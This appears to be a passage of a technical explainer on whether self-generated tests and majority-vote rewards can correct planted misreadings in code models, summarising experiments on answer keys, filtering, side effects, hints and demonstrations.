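2. The system worked out the answer key for that call.
3. The same model, shown only the specification and the call, predicted the output eight times.
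4. The system kept the task if between one and seven of the eight predictions matched the key.
5. It fine-tuned the model on up to two matching predictions per task, including their reasoning.

This method, called expert iteration, trains the model to imitate the answers that match the key. Unlike group relative policy optimisation, it never directly makes the other answers less likely.

The model practised predicting outputs, which is the tester's job, rather than writing code. Chauhan and colleagues avoided code writing because two programs that call the same Python function give the same result whatever the model thinks that function does, so a false belief about the function would never conflict with the answer key.

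They compared three versions of the loop:

| Version | Source of the answer key | Tasks on the misread phrases |
|---|---|---|
| Own key | the model's own program | yes |
| Independent key | a program that the original, unplanted model wrote from the same specification | yes |
| Control | the model's own program | no |

They measured the effect with probes, questions that never appeared in training. For "at most", 100 probes used lists that contain the limit, so the two readings give different answers. The truth rate is the share of right answers on these 100 probes. Another 50 used lists without the limit, where both readings give the same answer. For "the k-th smallest", the two readings give different answers on all 150 probes.

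### Three conditions for a correction

For a task to correct a misreading directly, three things have to happen:

- The model generates a task on which the misreading gives a wrong answer.
- The answer key contradicts the misreading on that task. To move the model toward the right reading, the key must also be correct.
- The model sometimes gives the key's answer and sometimes doesn't, so the task survives the filter.

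The last condition applies well beyond this loop, because a model trained with group relative policy optimisation also learns nothing from a task that it always fails. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, give the chance that a group of G answers contains both right and wrong ones, where p is the chance that each answer is right:

chance of a mixed group = 1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

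This chance, like the earlier chance of seeing both readings in a sample, falls quickly as right answers become rare. With eight answers, it is 22% when each has a 3% chance of being right and 0.8% when each has a 0.1% chance.

In practice it can be much lower, because right answers may cluster on a few tasks. The strongly planted model answered 3% of the "at most" probes correctly. At that rate, about 80 of the roughly 380 tasks with a correct key in the first round should have passed the filter, but only 9 did.

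### What happened to "at most"

The table gives the truth rate after three rounds. Chauhan and colleagues ran each version twice at each planting strength.

| Run | After planting | Own key | Control | Independent key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, first run | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| Strong, second run | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Weak, first run | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Weak, second run | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.29 |

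The model's own program gave the misread answer on all 1,302 "at most" tasks that the researchers audited. They note that this was almost guaranteed, because they had trained the model to write such programs. Training on the program's answers raised the share of misread answers from 75% to 83% and 88% in the weak runs, mainly because the model made fewer counting mistakes under the wrong reading. In the strong runs the share fell to 81%, but other wrong answers made up the difference, so a developer who tracked only the misreading would have mistaken the drop for progress.

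The independent key was right on 88% to 94% of the tasks in the rounds the researchers audited. On the rest, the original model's program crashed. No prediction matched a crash, so the filter removed those tasks and they did no harm. The researchers continued the best run for three more rounds, and its truth rate reached 0.88.

These results are an upper bound on what independence can achieve in this loop. The key writer was the same model before the researchers planted the misreading, so they knew it seldom made that error. A developer who uses another company's model to write the key can't assume the same, because different model families share many errors.

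It is less clear how the rest of the design affected the result. Each round trained on at most a few hundred examples, so a full-scale reinforcement learning run might correct the error faster. The planted errors came from a narrow set of templates, which may make them easier or harder to remove than errors a model picks up in its original training. Results also varied widely between runs. The run that improved fastest started with the fewest useful tasks, and the researchers can't explain why.

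It is also unclear whether the correction reached the model's code. In one strong run with the independent key, the model's own programs still gave the "less than" count on all 441 tasks checked after two rounds. Its predictions had improved only slightly by then, so this doesn't prove that training can correct the predictions without correcting the code. The researchers had planned to test code writing separately but dropped those tests.

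### Why "the k-th smallest" barely moved

The independent key was usually right about "the k-th smallest" too, counting from one on 395 of 428 tasks in the first round of a strong run. But the model almost never gave that answer, so the filter admitted one task in that round and 73 over six rounds. The misreading fell only from 100% to 96%.

In the weak runs, the original model's programs also counted from zero on 26% to 34% of these tasks, and about half the tasks that passed the filter had the misread answer as their key. A key writer can therefore be independent of the coder on one phrase but share its error on another.

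In one later run, the misreading fell from 90% after four rounds to 61% after five. When the drop began, the model had trained on only eight such tasks, two of them with the wrong key. Once right answers became more common, more tasks passed the filter, up to 133 in a round. A nearly identical run showed no such drop over its four rounds. The misreading can therefore decline during this training, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

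### Errors that nobody planted

The same study also looked at two mistakes the model already made about Python. It rounded 54.5 to 55, although Python rounds exact halves to the nearest even number and gives 54. It also mishandled division and remainders with negative numbers. Running the program gives a reliable key for these mistakes, because they concern what Python does rather than what a sentence means.

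After three rounds, the rounding error fell from about 61% of answers to 4% in both runs, and the division error fell from about 41% to 10% and 6%. In the control runs, which never trained on such cases, the rounding error was still at 37% and 56%, and the division error at 33% and 39%. So the loop can remove errors that come from ordinary training. The results were worse and less consistent when the key was the model's own unchecked answers, and in one of those runs the rounding error rose to 67%.

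### The corrected model's new mistake

For the list [3, 4, 6, 8] and n = 5, "at most" and "less than" both give 2 because the limit isn't in the list. The planted model usually got such questions right. After training on the independent key, the model often answered 3 because it also counted the 6.

By round three, the corrected models gave too high a count on 18% to 38% of their answers to probes without the limit, compared with 1% to 7% for the planted models. In the best run, the error was most common when the next value up was n + 1, at 78% of answers. It never occurred when the list had no value above the limit, so the model had not simply learned to add one.

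Chauhan and colleagues offer three explanations that they can't separate. First, only 4 of the 10,924 generated "at most" training tasks had a list without the limit, so nearly every correction fits both "count the values up to n" and "count up to the first value at or above n" equally well. Second, the filter checks only the final answer. In 11% of the 840 pieces of training reasoning they could analyse, the model listed a value above the limit and still reached the right total. Third, every planting example had the limit in the list, so the model may have learned to expect it there.

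This training can do more harm than good. In the best run, accuracy on lists with the limit rose from 3% to 88% over six rounds. On lists without it, the model's single most likely answer was right on 37 of 50 probes at the start but only 23 at the end. These two results are only roughly comparable because the answers were sampled differently. But they imply that the corrected model does worse overall if fewer than about a quarter of lists contain the limit, which could easily be true of prices and budgets.

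The researchers saw similar side effects for the Python errors, but less consistently. After training, models often gave 9 as the remainder of −90 divided by 9, instead of the correct answer, 0. One control run showed the same error to some degree, so the corrective tasks can't be its only cause.

A coder may be less prone to this mistake than a model that predicts outputs. A program that uses ≤ handles both lists correctly, and few programmers or models would write code that searches for the next value above the limit. But a tester that makes this mistake would expect 3 for [3, 4, 6, 8] and fail every correct program. Boundary tests should therefore come in pairs, one with a list that contains the limit n and one with a list that contains n + 1 but not n.

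### When the generator rewrites the task

In two further runs, Chauhan and colleagues tried to remedy this by asking for the missing cases. They used half of the "at most" requests for topics such as counting values up to a limit that does not appear in the list. The planted model wrote 2,061 tasks on these topics that the researchers could check, and all of them had the limit in the list.

The model often changed the specification instead of the input. Sometimes it added an assumption that its own input violated, such as "assuming no value is exactly n", and sometimes it redefined the task with a clause such as "the cap value itself does not count". The independent key writer then followed the changed specification and excluded the limit, so its answer agreed with the misreading.

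The researchers didn't notice this during the runs because they had treated agreement between the two keys as a sign that the limit was absent. One of the runs therefore trained on 54 to 88 tasks per round that rewarded the "less than" count. The truth rates after three rounds were only 0.14 and 0.10. Neither run tested whether the missing cases would have prevented the new mistake.

The original model did better but had the same tendency. In one round, it left out the limit in 46 of its 170 checkable tasks on these topics (27%). Among the other 124, it added an assumption to 31 and a redefinition to 36. Planting therefore made the model always include the limit, but the original model was already rewriting tasks. A developer can catch this problem with one line of code that checks whether n is in the list, which is safer than inferring it from the answers.

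Generated questions can also get worse as training goes on. *Questioning the Questions* (2026) examined R-Zero, a system in which a model writes its own reasoning problems and learns from its most common answers. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of a sample of questions valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero keeps questions that the model answers consistently enough. In the fifth round, only 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid, so filtering by agreement had made the training data worse.

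### Do majority rewards preserve errors elsewhere?

Most of the other evidence comes from mathematics, where researchers train a model on questions without answers by rewarding whichever answer it gives most often. This is a consensus reward without any tests. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show why it tends to strengthen an existing preference. If training fully optimised the reward for the current majority answer, the odds of that answer would become

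new odds = old odds × e^(1/β)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose the factor is 2 and the majority answer, which is wrong, starts at 60%. It would rise to 75%, then 86%, then 92%. Real updates move only part of the way each time. In a related experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 maths problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. On 22 of them, the model's most likely answer stayed right or stayed wrong.

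Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, followed individual problems through majority-vote training of three models. Accuracy fell on 21.6% of problems, while only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. The average score can hide these losses. Llama-3.2-3B's score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from 43.9% to 52.1% even though it got worse on 53.8% of the problems, which suggests that many of the falls were modest. Qwen3-4B, which already solved most of the problems reliably, got worse on only 0.8%. *TRUER* (2026) audited a different small model on the same benchmark and found that rewards for wrong answers made up 82% of all reward errors late in training.

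Once a wrong answer dominates, further training rarely changes it. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained three models on multiple-choice questions and counted a question as decided once one answer reached 95%. In the runs they continued, none of 1,792 decided questions later switched answers. They also found that when two answers start nearly level, chance in the first few batches can make the one slightly behind dominate. A misreading that begins slightly below half can therefore still take over.

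There is strong evidence on the other side. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that a wrong reward on one question matters little, because each update combines many questions and the question's own contribution accounts for less than 1% of the change in its output. If the errors on different questions are unrelated, they cancel out. The researchers compared the direction of the update under faulty rewards with its direction under correct ones, using a score of 1 for the same direction and 0 for no relation:

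| Rewards changed | At random | By one shared rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 31% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

The random scores slightly above 1 are sampling error. Majority voting behaved like the random case on all five models tested. After 20 training steps with majority rewards, Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had previously been wrong. The model had not trained on those problems.

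This qualifies the earlier "at most n" example, which followed one task in isolation. If a model misreads a single odd task, the rest of the batch may well repair the error, but if it misreads a common phrase, the wrong rewards push it in the same direction on every task that contains the phrase. Wilson and colleagues expect majority rewards to fail on widely shared misconceptions and on questions that training revisits many times. However, the shared rule in their experiment depended on the length of the answer, so they have not measured how a misreading behaves. The own-key runs are closer to a misreading, and the truth rate did not rise in them.

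For code, the closest comparison uses confidence instead of votes. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 6,753 programming problems. With one confidence reward, the model scored 16.6% on LiveCodeBench after 30 steps, but its score then levelled off or fell. With another, it scored 9.3% after 200 steps. With rewards from real tests, its score kept improving and reached 15.4% at step 100. The confidence-trained models had mostly learned to shorten their answers, from about 7,300 tokens to 1,050 or fewer, so these results are evidence against confidence as a reward but provide little evidence about misreadings.

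### Starting a correction

Training can protect the right answer if it still appears among the samples. Lin and colleagues give a small reward to any minority answer with at least a quarter of the votes while the majority keeps changing. They also give smaller rewards to unstable majorities and often skip updates on problems that were once disputed but have settled on one answer. Together, these changes cut the share of problems on which Llama-3.2-3B got worse from 60.2% to 28.0%. The two correct programs in the "at most n" example would just meet the one-quarter threshold, but a model that counts from zero 99% of the time would seldom produce a large enough minority.

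More sampling is an inefficient way to find an answer that rare. *POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) tested several standard ways to encourage exploration on maths problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. Neither rewarding more varied output nor mixing in easier problems made more problems solvable.

The researchers improved the model by adding a hint, the opening of a human-written solution, to the prompt for half of the training tasks. The model solved about 10% more of the hard problems, and the gain carried over to versions without the hint. This carry-over depended on the model working through the hint again in its own reasoning. When the researchers told it in the prompt not to repeat any of the given steps, it did better with hints and worse without them.

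For "the k-th smallest", a developer could add "counting from one" to half of the tasks. The risk is that the model learns to count from one only when told to. Xia and colleagues measure this risk as hint reliance, the average of

log(probability of the answer with the hint / probability without it)

over the correct answers that the model gives with the hint. Their mathematics implies that reliance is at least log(p_h / p), where p_h and p are the success rates with and without the hint. A hint that raises success from 1% to 50% therefore has a reliance of at least 3.9, however carefully someone words it. Xia and colleagues train a second model to write hints with low reliance, based on the first model's wrong attempt and a reference solution. That suits problems where the model needs a nudge, but a confident misreading starts with a very low p, so any hint that fixes it will score badly.

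Demonstrations avoid this difficulty because they train the model on the original wording. In *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026), one copy of the model is given the reference solution and another is given only the problem. The second copy writes an answer, and training moves its next-token probabilities toward those of the first copy, so no sampled answer has to be right. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model uses a written critique to revise a wrong first attempt, and training then makes the improved answer more likely on the first try.

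A developer could apply the same idea to a misread phrase: collect answers to a clarified version of each task, then train the model to give those answers under the original wording. Someone still has to know which reading is right, and the examples need inputs on both sides of the boundary. Chauhan and colleagues suggest extra samples, hints or demonstrations for the errors that their filter blocked, but they tested none of these. The hint experiments used maths problems without planted misreadings.
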